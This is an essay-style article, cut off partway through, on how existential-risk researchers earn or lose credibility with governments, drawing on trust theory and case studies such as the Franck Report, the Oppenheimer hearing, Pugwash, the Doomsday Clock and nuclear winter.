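# How existential-risk researchers win and lose credibility with governments and the public

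## What credibility is and why it is hard to earn for rare catastrophes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The candidates researchers discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A wider term, global catastrophic risk, covers worldwide disasters whether or not humanity would recover. Researchers can do little about these dangers alone, because governments own the arsenals and write the rules for laboratories and companies. The research has practical effect only if officials, and often voters, accept what researchers tell them about events that have mostly never happened.

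The oldest groups in the field came out of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes how scientists who had stayed in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to educate the public, and many of them helped set up a federation in Washington to be near decision-makers. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, gave scientists on both sides of the Cold War a way to talk to each other. University centres came about half a century later: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which ran from 2005 to 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Much of the field's money and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its largest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving,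 a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Many effective altruists believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The newest organisations work mainly on AI safety. They include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and teams inside AI companies.

In 1945, a physicist who had helped build the atomic bomb had to do little to establish credibility, but a philosopher funded by a movement a minister has never heard of has to do much more.

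### Trust, credibility and legitimacy

Much of the research on trust starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control that party. Officials who act on a warning are in this position because they spend money and political capital on a claim they usually cannot check.

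In the model, trust depends partly on how readily a person trusts people in general, and partly on three qualities the person sees in the other party. Ability is skill in a specific domain. Benevolence is wishing the person well for reasons other than profit. Integrity is holding to principles the person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Credibility is narrower than trust. It is the degree to which an audience considers a source competent and honest on the matter in question. Competence corresponds to ability. Honesty corresponds mostly to integrity, but also partly to benevolence, because a source with something to gain by lying looks less honest.

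Ability is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust a technical specialist with its analysis but not send that person to meet an important customer. Integrity depends on the audience's values. An adviser who gives great weight to people living thousands of years from now may be consistent and still fail this test with a minister who thinks governments answer to present voters. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the parties have had too few dealings to judge each other's benevolence and must rely partly on what others report. If they are right, a young field's reputation is unusually vulnerable to the conduct of its friends and funders. However, their model concerns two parties in an organisation, and they offered it as a set of propositions to test. Applying it to ministries, and even more so to the general public, is an extrapolation.

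An official may believe an adviser and still not use the advice. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and concluded that users must find scientific information salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a decision the user faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the audience judges that its source is entitled to influence the decision and reached the advice fairly. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a companion article, likewise found that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they strengthen all three qualities together.

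Advice can fail because of a serious shortfall in just one respect. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, addressed questions that did not much interest the governments it was meant for, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their own scientists. Fixing one shortfall can also worsen another. Involving officials in a study makes it more relevant to them but can make the science look political.

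Most officials cannot evaluate a climate model or an argument about machine intelligence for themselves, so they judge by proxy, as Cash and colleagues put it, looking at whether the process seemed scientific, which known experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before.

Fame, access and influence often accompany credibility, but each can occur without it. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, remained famous after he lost his credibility in medicine. He had two Nobel Prizes when he began to promote very large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) recounts that researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, and that the medical establishment dismissed him as a crackpot.

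Access means being able to put a case to the people who decide. AI researchers who wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons talked directly with diplomats at the United Nations negotiations, and about 4,500 of their colleagues signed a 2015 open letter. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) credited them with putting the subject firmly on the international agenda, although they had not obtained a ban.

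Advisers have influence when an institution changes what it does because of their advice, whether or not it believes them. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributed such successes largely to bargaining power. Skilled AI staff were scarce, so management had reason to give way even if it found their argument unconvincing.

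### Epistemic communities

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who press a common policy on governments. The standard definition comes from Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on knowledge and power. The members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. An interest group may share much of this, but Haas says members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes.

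Such a community gains influence when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and are unsure what their own country's interests are. Officials then turn to specialists, often only after a crisis has disrupted their routines. By explaining the causes, the specialists rule out some options and draw attention to others. If they then take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis. Some officials consult specialists in bad faith, wanting support for a decision they have already made or somebody to share the blame if it goes wrong.

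Disagreement among experts weakens their influence. Haas observed that when evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into camps, governments tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Complete unity does not seem to be necessary, though. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with enough common ground to oppose their rivals together. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, which leaves gaps in the wider evidence. Haas also set out to explain the political influence of experts, and deliberately left aside whether their advice was correct.

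Belfield took five conditions for persuasion from Cross and applied them to AI researchers. He worked at the Cambridge centre, so he was writing partly about his own colleagues.

| Condition for persuading governments | Belfield's judgement of AI researchers in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Met, and likely to last, although the novelty will fade |
| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Met in both companies and governments |
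| Respected figures exist, the problem involves technical systems, and the experts' aims fit existing institutional norms | Largely met, for example by data on bias and errors in AI systems; no data on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
| The experts act early, or while the matter is still technical | Met around 2015; harder as the terms of debate become fixed |
| The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals | Met so far; doubtful for the future, above all on military work |

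He concluded that the period of easy influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to end. His "AI community" included campaigners and staff of non-governmental organisations as well as researchers. That stretches the concept, because it is far from clear that campaigners would leave the debate if the evidence turned against their position.

### Why rare catastrophes are a hard case

The gap Belfield describes in the data on autonomous weapons existed because armies had not yet used them, so there were no victims to count. This gap is most extreme for existential risk. El Niño forecasters can build a reputation because the event recurs, and farmers and water managers see each time whether the drought came. Human extinction can happen only once, and no one would survive to credit a correct forecast. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from models, smaller disasters and near misses.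 The public wants to know how large the risk is and when it will arrive, and Beard and Bronson concede that this demand has encouraged some in the field to make claims that the facts did not later support.

Success also makes credibility harder to earn, because a prevented disaster looks the same from outside as a false alarm. President Kennedy predicted that there might be 25 states with nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Only ten have ever developed them, and one of those, South Africa, has disarmed. Beard and Bronson count this as evidence that policy can reduce risk, and note that by some estimates as many as 56 states have at some time been capable of a weapons programme. A sceptic can reply that Kennedy exaggerated. Settling the argument requires evidence about why particular governments stopped or never started, not just the number of nuclear states.

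Even a numerical estimate is hard to refute. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that put the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%. That estimate left a 39% chance of no war, so the fact that none happened is only weak evidence against it. Avoiding war would have been about two and a half times as likely if the risk had been close to zero, but that difference gives an official who already leaned strongly either way little reason to change sides.

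Feedback on the researchers' own work is slow as well. Someone who works on AI safety today may wait decades to see whether a catastrophe happens, and will probably never learn whether the work made a difference. In the meantime, feedback comes from colleagues as citations, grants and invitations. These show what others in the field think of the work, but a whole field can be wrong. Pandemic advisers see their advice tested within weeks, which is one reason some existential-risk researchers turned to COVID-19 in 2020.

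Scientists have nevertheless been believed when they had no record of harm to support their warning. In the 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg and others asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that no accident had occurred, and that Berg later acknowledged there were no concrete data showing a danger to health and none ruling one out. As far as anyone can tell, researchers observed the moratorium. The guidelines agreed at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, became the basis for much of the later regulation in the United States and elsewhere.

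The trust model may explain why this worked. The people giving the warning knew the experiments best, and heeding it held back their own research. Their legitimacy was weaker, because about 150 molecular biologists attended with only a handful of lawyers and a single bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The arrangement also raised the suspicion that the scientists were regulating themselves lightly to avoid stricter outside rules. It is still unknown whether the moratorium prevented any harm.

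### Carrying a reputation from one field to another

Researchers who cannot show a track record on the catastrophe itself may point to a record elsewhere, such as correctly predicting an earlier crisis or a distinguished career in a related science. Reputation transfer means using a source's good or bad record in one domain as evidence about that source in another.

Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. He defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions need evidence or skills from two or more fields, so a specialist in just one of them may trespass without noticing. Ballantyne doubts that good reasoning in one field carries over to another, as such a specialist might claim, and he draws on psychological experiments about the transfer of learning.

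In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at a target under water. Some had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit the target again. The new task was very close to the old one, and skills transfer much less reliably to tasks that differ more. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in a school setting. A study of historians found partial transfer. Even historians who did not specialize in American history read documents about a battle of the American Revolution better than high-school students did, but the specialists did best. An expert who has just entered a new field usually has no record there to show that the skill has transferred.

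Almost every question about existential risk crosses fields. Estimating what a nuclear war would do to the world's harvests requires knowledge of targeting, fires, the upper atmosphere and crops. Ballantyne himself suspects that people must trespass outside their fields to answer most important questions, and recommends that they work with experts from the other field when they do. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can point to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have allowed. They add that a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. An official can test this by checking whether the adviser takes the specialists' own debates seriously.

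The official has a somewhat different problem from the trespasser, however. The adviser's past record may be weak evidence and still be worth something, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain adviser is a generally careful reasoner. A careful reasoner makes a correct early call about a pandemic with probability 0.8, and any other adviser with probability 0.4. The adviser has also issued a warning about AI, which is sound with probability 0.6 if the adviser is careful and 0.3 if not. Before the pandemic, the official's trust in the AI warning should be

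0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39.

The adviser then gets the pandemic right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is careful rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46,

and trust in the AI warning rises to

0.46 × 0.6 + 0.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.44.

In this example, an impressive success on pandemics raises trust in the adviser's judgment about AI by about five percentage points. A wrong call would have lowered it by about as much, to 0.34. No number of correct pandemic calls could raise it above 0.6, because even an adviser known to be careful is often wrong about AI in this example. The calculation also assumes that carefulness is a general trait that helps with both subjects. If the adviser was right because of skill specific to epidemics, trust on AI stays at 0.39.

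The official should also trust an adviser less if the adviser was not chosen in advance but picked out afterwards for having been right, as often happens. Suppose only ten of a hundred commentators are careful. On average, eight of the careful ones and 36 of the others will call the pandemic correctly. A person picked from these 44 has an 18% chance of being careful, and the official should give that person's AI warning a probability of about 0.35. This is lower than the 0.39 for the original adviser's warning before that adviser had made any call.

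The discount is larger still when one person's success is used to argue for a whole school of thought. Suppose the 30% applies to a group of ten advisers who are either all careful or all not. At least one of them is almost certain to be right if they are careful, and the chance is still above 99% if they are not, so the official learns practically nothing from hearing about that one success. Learning that eight of the ten were right would raise trust in the group's AI warning to about 0.58 if they made their calls independently, but that is a strong assumption for people who read one another's work.

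## The atomic scientists, 1945–1963

In early 1945 few people outside the Manhattan Project knew that the United States was building an atomic bomb. The physicists on the project had high standing with the officials who employed them, but only on physics and engineering. Over the next eighteen years they tried to use that standing to influence how governments controlled the bomb.

### The Franck Report

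The first attempt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had built the first nuclear reactor. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee of seven that included the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physicist Leo Szilard. They finished a secret report on 11 June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) does not claim to speak with authority on national or international policy. It says the scientists had a duty to speak because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

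The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere understood the basic facts and the Soviet Union was likely to have uranium. A larger stockpile would not bring safety either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Only an international agreement could prevent this, and it would require trust. Dropping the bomb on Japan without warning might destroy that trust, so the report proposed demonstrating it first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was hopeless, the report argued, the United States would still gain by waiting to reveal the bomb until it had a large stockpile, because an arms race would start as soon as other countries saw the bomb work.

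The committee forecast well on matters close to physics. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to take far longer. The committee did less well on public opinion. It doubted that Americans who understood the effects of atomic bombs would support using them first, but a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% approved of the bombing. The poll was an imperfect test of the committee's view, because most respondents still knew little about the effects.

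Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Stimson's advisers on the bomb, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using it on Japan without warning. The Chicago proposal went to a Scientific Panel, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes as connecting the laboratories with the policy makers. Its members were Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. On 16 June they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, though they disclaimed any special competence in political, social and military problems.

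Officials thus had physicists on both sides, and the ones they knew best supported the existing plan. The Franck committee had also reported late, and secrecy prevented it from appealing to anyone else. After the report was filed, military censors blacked out some lines and altered others. They changed the committee's statement that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket to say a thousand times.

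### Civilian control and the *Bulletin*

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and Congress had to decide who would run the atomic programme. The War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers hold the top posts and made scientists liable to long prison terms for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it. Many younger colleagues did not, and went to Washington to explain the bomb to members of Congress and journalists. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945, and President Truman signed a version of it, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

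The act gave control to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians and created a General Advisory Committee of scientists. The scientists had asked for something that already fitted American ideas about civilian government, on a subject that few politicians understood. They were not solely responsible for the result, because Truman had also turned against the War Department's bill. They got only part of what they wanted. The act kept strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst breaches, and gave the military a formal liaison committee. International control, which mattered more to most of them, failed when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan at the United Nations.

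The same campaign produced the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It was founded by the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group open to any past or present scientific employee of the Manhattan Project, according to an article on the *Bulletin* on the EA Forum, a website run by effective altruists. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, became an editor, and the first issue appeared in December 1945. According to Beard and Bronson, the founders wrote for the public because they believed that politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure. In May 1946 the *Bulletin* printed a censored text of the Franck Report. An officer who handled the request to declassify it supposed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. If so, they were already trying to establish a track record.

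### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

The Soviet test of August 1949 led some scientists and politicians to call for a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. In this weapon an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which releases energy as its nuclei fuse. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

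No member of the General Advisory Committee would endorse the crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee (1949) explained that the design would almost certainly need tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen, to start the reaction. Only exploding a device could show whether a design worked, and many tests might be necessary. It was also unclear whether the weapon would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs. Yet the committee thought that an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that adding more deuterium could make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended looking for ways to produce more fissionable material and making atomic weapons available for use on the battlefield.

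Their main objection followed from the lack of an upper limit on the weapon's power. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, signed an annex recommending that the United States never build it. They expected it to kill vast numbers of civilians and thought it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also worried about radioactivity spreading worldwide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex that used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but gave more conditional advice. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who cheated.

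The committee had to make judgements about strategy and Stalin's likely behaviour, as well as physics, to reach this conclusion. The majority asserted that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, that atomic bombs would be adequate for retaliation, and that American restraint might set an example. A reader who disagreed with these judgements could accept every technical statement in the report and still support building the hydrogen bomb.

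In November 1949, David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Truman a memorandum recording the commissioners' three-to-two split over the hydrogen bomb (Lilienthal 1949, later printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed building it. Lilienthal argued that it would add little to American strength and would persuade much of the world that the country had given up on peace. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean thought that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe. All five accepted the same technical premises, including that the Soviet Union could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the United States.

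Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, had studied military and diplomatic questions for eight years, but he told Truman that he was "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field". He therefore asked for an early review of any decision not to build. The memorandum also warned that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the bomb while equally distinguished people opposed it. A congressional subcommittee had returned from Los Alamos and Berkeley enthusiastic, and Senator McMahon, whose bill had given the scientists civilian control three years earlier, planned to take up the matter within weeks.

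Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence, and the two secretaries favoured going ahead. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman (1950) announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, citing his responsibility as Commander in Chief to see that the country could defend itself. He could have reached this decision without thinking the committee wrong about deuterium, simply by giving more weight than its members did to the possibility of facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one.

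The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, using a design that the committee had not seen. The Soviet Union tested a weapon of comparable design in 1955, although the committee's majority had not been certain it would do so within a decade. Even so, Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, later judged the overruled advice basically correct. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government founded to speed up work on the weapon, so he had no obvious reason to take Oppenheimer's side. He argued that the United States could have waited safely even if the Soviet Union had gone first, because very large atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while the United States caught up. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.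 His account is strong evidence against the hope of leading by example, but much weaker evidence against York's argument, which did not depend on Soviet restraint.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

By 1953 Strauss chaired the commission. That November William Borden, a former chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a letter with 24 allegations. All but one concerned his ties to communists and left-wing causes, mostly before and during the war, and what he had told security officers about them. Nichols alleged in the last one that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists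 from working on it.

A three-member board heard the case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, was a university president and former secretary of the army. Oppenheimer did himself the most harm. In 1943 he had told army security officers that an intermediary had approached several scientists about passing information to the Soviet Union. Under cross-examination he admitted that he had invented this story. A friend, Haakon Chevalier, had raised the matter only with him, and he had withheld Chevalier's name for months. Many eminent scientists and officials testified to his loyalty and his service. Edward Teller, the leading scientific advocate of the hydrogen bomb, also said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

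The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The majority found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, then gave four reasons for excluding him:

- his conduct and associations showed a serious disregard for security rules;
- other people could influence him in ways that might endanger security;
- his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role;
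- he had been less than candid in parts of his testimony.

The chemist Ward Evans dissented, objecting that the government had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 when it already had most of the same information.

Nichols (1954), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, had told Oppenheimer that he, as general manager, would make a recommendation and the commissioners would decide. He sided with the board's majority. The commissioners refused to hear Oppenheimer's lawyers in person and gave them until 7 June to file a brief. While the commissioners considered the case, the chairman of the congressional committee said he might hold hearings if they cleared Oppenheimer, but not if they upheld the board, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1954). The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced its decision on 29 June, one day before the clearance would have expired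 anyway. Four of the five commissioners voted against Oppenheimer, and Smyth dissented. The majority cited "fundamental defects" of character and associations with communists that went beyond prudence, and said his views on the hydrogen bomb had played no part.

In the terms of the trust model, the majority granted Oppenheimer's ability and attacked his integrity, and this was enough to end his work as an adviser. More expertise is little help in answering such an attack. The attack also had some basis, since he had lied to security officers in 1943. It is still disputed how far the hearing was a punishment for his advice in 1949. Strauss, who had favoured the hydrogen bomb in 1949, voted against Oppenheimer in 1954, while Smyth, who had opposed the bomb, voted for him. The board openly counted Oppenheimer's conduct over the bomb against him, and a scientist who read its findings could reasonably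 conclude that giving unwelcome advice was dangerous.

The government rehabilitated Oppenheimer in stages. In 1963 President Johnson gave him the Atomic Energy Commission's Enrico Fermi Award, but his clearance stayed revoked, and he died in 1967. On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, Secretary of Energy, whose department had inherited the commission's functions, vacated the 1954 decision. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the process was flawed and had broken the commission's own regulations, and that later evidence had further affirmed Oppenheimer's loyalty. The FBI had tapped his telephone and passed on what it learned of his talks with his lawyers, and the commission's counsel had used files that the defence could not see. A memo quoted in the online guide *In the Matter of J.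 Robert Oppenheimer* concluded that the failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding", but did not address the merits of the case.

Physicists as a group kept their access to government. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. Its members included Rabi, who had signed the minority annex in 1949 and testified for Oppenheimer in 1954.

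### Pugwash and the test ban

Advising one government gave scientists no way to persuade its rival. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat brought together 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb.

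The meetings that followed had rules to protect participants. They met in private and did not attribute remarks, so a speaker could try out an idea without seeing it in a newspaper. They attended as individuals, so nothing they said committed a government. They spent much of their time on technical questions, such as how to detect a nuclear test, where American and Soviet physicists accepted the same kinds of evidence. In this respect they resembled an epistemic community with members on both sides of the Cold War. No single government paid for the conferences. Sundaram notes that national groups came to host them, each with its own affiliations and ways of raising money.

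Soviet participants were less independent than Western ones. They could not travel without the state's permission, and some American politicians regarded the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. But their dependence was also useful, because a Soviet academician who could get permission to attend could probably also get a hearing in Moscow. Some Americans were well connected too. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser the following year.

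Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with "vital background work" on several treaties, beginning with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Rachel Bronson headed the *Bulletin*, which has close historical ties to Pugwash, when she co-wrote the chapter. It does not trace how the work reached the negotiators. The best evidence that Pugwash influenced them comes from the dispute over inspections. Negotiators wanted to ban all tests, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore demanded inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would reduce the need for inspectors. In December Nikita Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations, along with two or three inspections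 a year.

This is a good example of a private proposal entering official diplomacy, but the Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. It needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. Pugwash's most traceable contribution was therefore to the failed negotiations for a comprehensive ban.

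Factors other than Pugwash could explain the partial treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public for years, and Linus Pauling had collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists against testing. Official experts from East and West had been meeting in Geneva since 1958 to discuss how to detect tests. The Pugwash conferences may still have helped by teaching each side how the other thought, but few documents would record that. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their work against nuclear arms, but the prize is better evidence of their standing than of what caused the treaty.

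### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin* continued to address the public, most famously through the Doomsday Clock, which began as a magazine cover. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew a clock showing seven minutes to midnight, where midnight meant catastrophe. She chose the time because it looked good to her eye, according to *Doomsday Clockwork* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2015), by the *Bulletin*'s former director Kennette Benedict. After the Soviet test of 1949, Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes to midnight, and he alone decided the setting until he died in 1973. Since then a Science and Security Board of scientists and other experts has set the clock, after consulting colleagues and a Board of Sponsors that includes Nobel laureates.

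The board looks at trends such as the number of warheads and the concentration of carbon dioxide, and at whether governments keep their agreements. It has considered climate change since 2007. On 27 January 2026 it moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and called for limits on nuclear arsenals and international guidelines on AI (*Bulletin*, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The Clock still showed that time in the *Bulletin*'s *November 2026* issue.

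Critics object that the Doomsday Clock looks like a scientific instrument but measures a committee's opinion. The *New Statesman* (2023) asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. It also pointed out that the hand has never been more than 17 minutes from midnight, and compared this to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never falls below 99. Michael Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, complained that the Clock is not accurate scientific forecasting, although its keepers want it to be seen as more than a publicity device.

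The *Bulletin* concedes much of this. Benedict wrote that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and compared the board to a doctor who diagnoses from both test results and symptoms that are harder to measure. In *Scientific American*'s *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, the *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, said that the setting comes from the best judgement of top experts, not from an equation. The comparison with a doctor is only partly convincing, because doctors see many patients and learn which diagnoses were wrong, while the board has only one case and attaches no probability to any setting.

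The Cuban Missile Crisis showed that the Doomsday Clock is a poor measure of immediate danger. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout, because the *Bulletin* knew too little about the standoff as it happened, and the *Bulletin* moved it back to twelve after the test ban treaty. This is defensible as a summary of trends, but a newspaper reader who used the Clock to gauge the risk during the crisis would have been badly misled.

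Benedict also defended the Clock against the charge of serving a political agenda, noting that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it. The *Bulletin* has reset it six times since then, every time closer to midnight. Those moves may accurately reflect the state of the world, but they weaken her defence. In January 2026 Joseph Cirincione, a veteran arms control expert who shares the board's alarm, told 404 Media he feared the Clock would lose its power so close to midnight (*The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?*, 2026). He would still keep it, because he said no other symbol of nuclear risk had reached nearly as many people. Alexandra Bell, who now runs the *Bulletin*, made the same case and asked whether a plain statement by a group of scientists would get as much attention.

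## Nuclear winter: a public warning and a scientific dispute

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the land enough to ruin harvests, even in countries far from the fighting. Scientists presented it to the American public in the autumn of 1983, when tension between the superpowers was high and a large protest movement wanted them to freeze their arsenals. These scientists, unlike the keepers of the Doomsday Clock, had a calculation that others could repeat and correct.

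### From burning cities to failed harvests

Weapons experts had studied blast and radiation for decades without asking how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. Outsiders raised the question after the Swedish journal *Ambio* commissioned the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about damage to the ozone layer. He and John Birks also looked at fires, and in 1982 they estimated that a nuclear war would release very large quantities of smoke.

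Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then worked out what this might do to temperatures. According to Burr's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, only Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons before. The others knew about dust storms on Mars, volcanoes and asteroid impacts. They were trespassing in Ballantyne's sense, but they brought skills that the weapons experts had not applied to the problem. Their 1983 paper, *Nuclear winter*, became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

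According to the nuclear winter argument, a nuclear explosion over a city ignites buildings and fuel across a wide area, and a small percentage of what burns turns into black smoke. The heat carries the smoke upwards. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it but leaves the ground below darker and colder. Crops then fail for lack of warmth and light.

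Even a modest cooling would do harm. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, pointed out that the eruption of Tambora in 1815 lowered average global temperatures by only about 1°C, yet hard freezes followed the next year. He also explained that hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had caused no noticeable cooling because the tests were spread over many years, took place in deserts, on atolls and on tundra, and started no fires.

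TTAPS modelled several dozen hypothetical nuclear wars. For each one, it estimated the smoke and dust, then used one model to follow the particles and another to calculate how sunlight and heat would move through the air. In the baseline case, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons in 10,400 bursts. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

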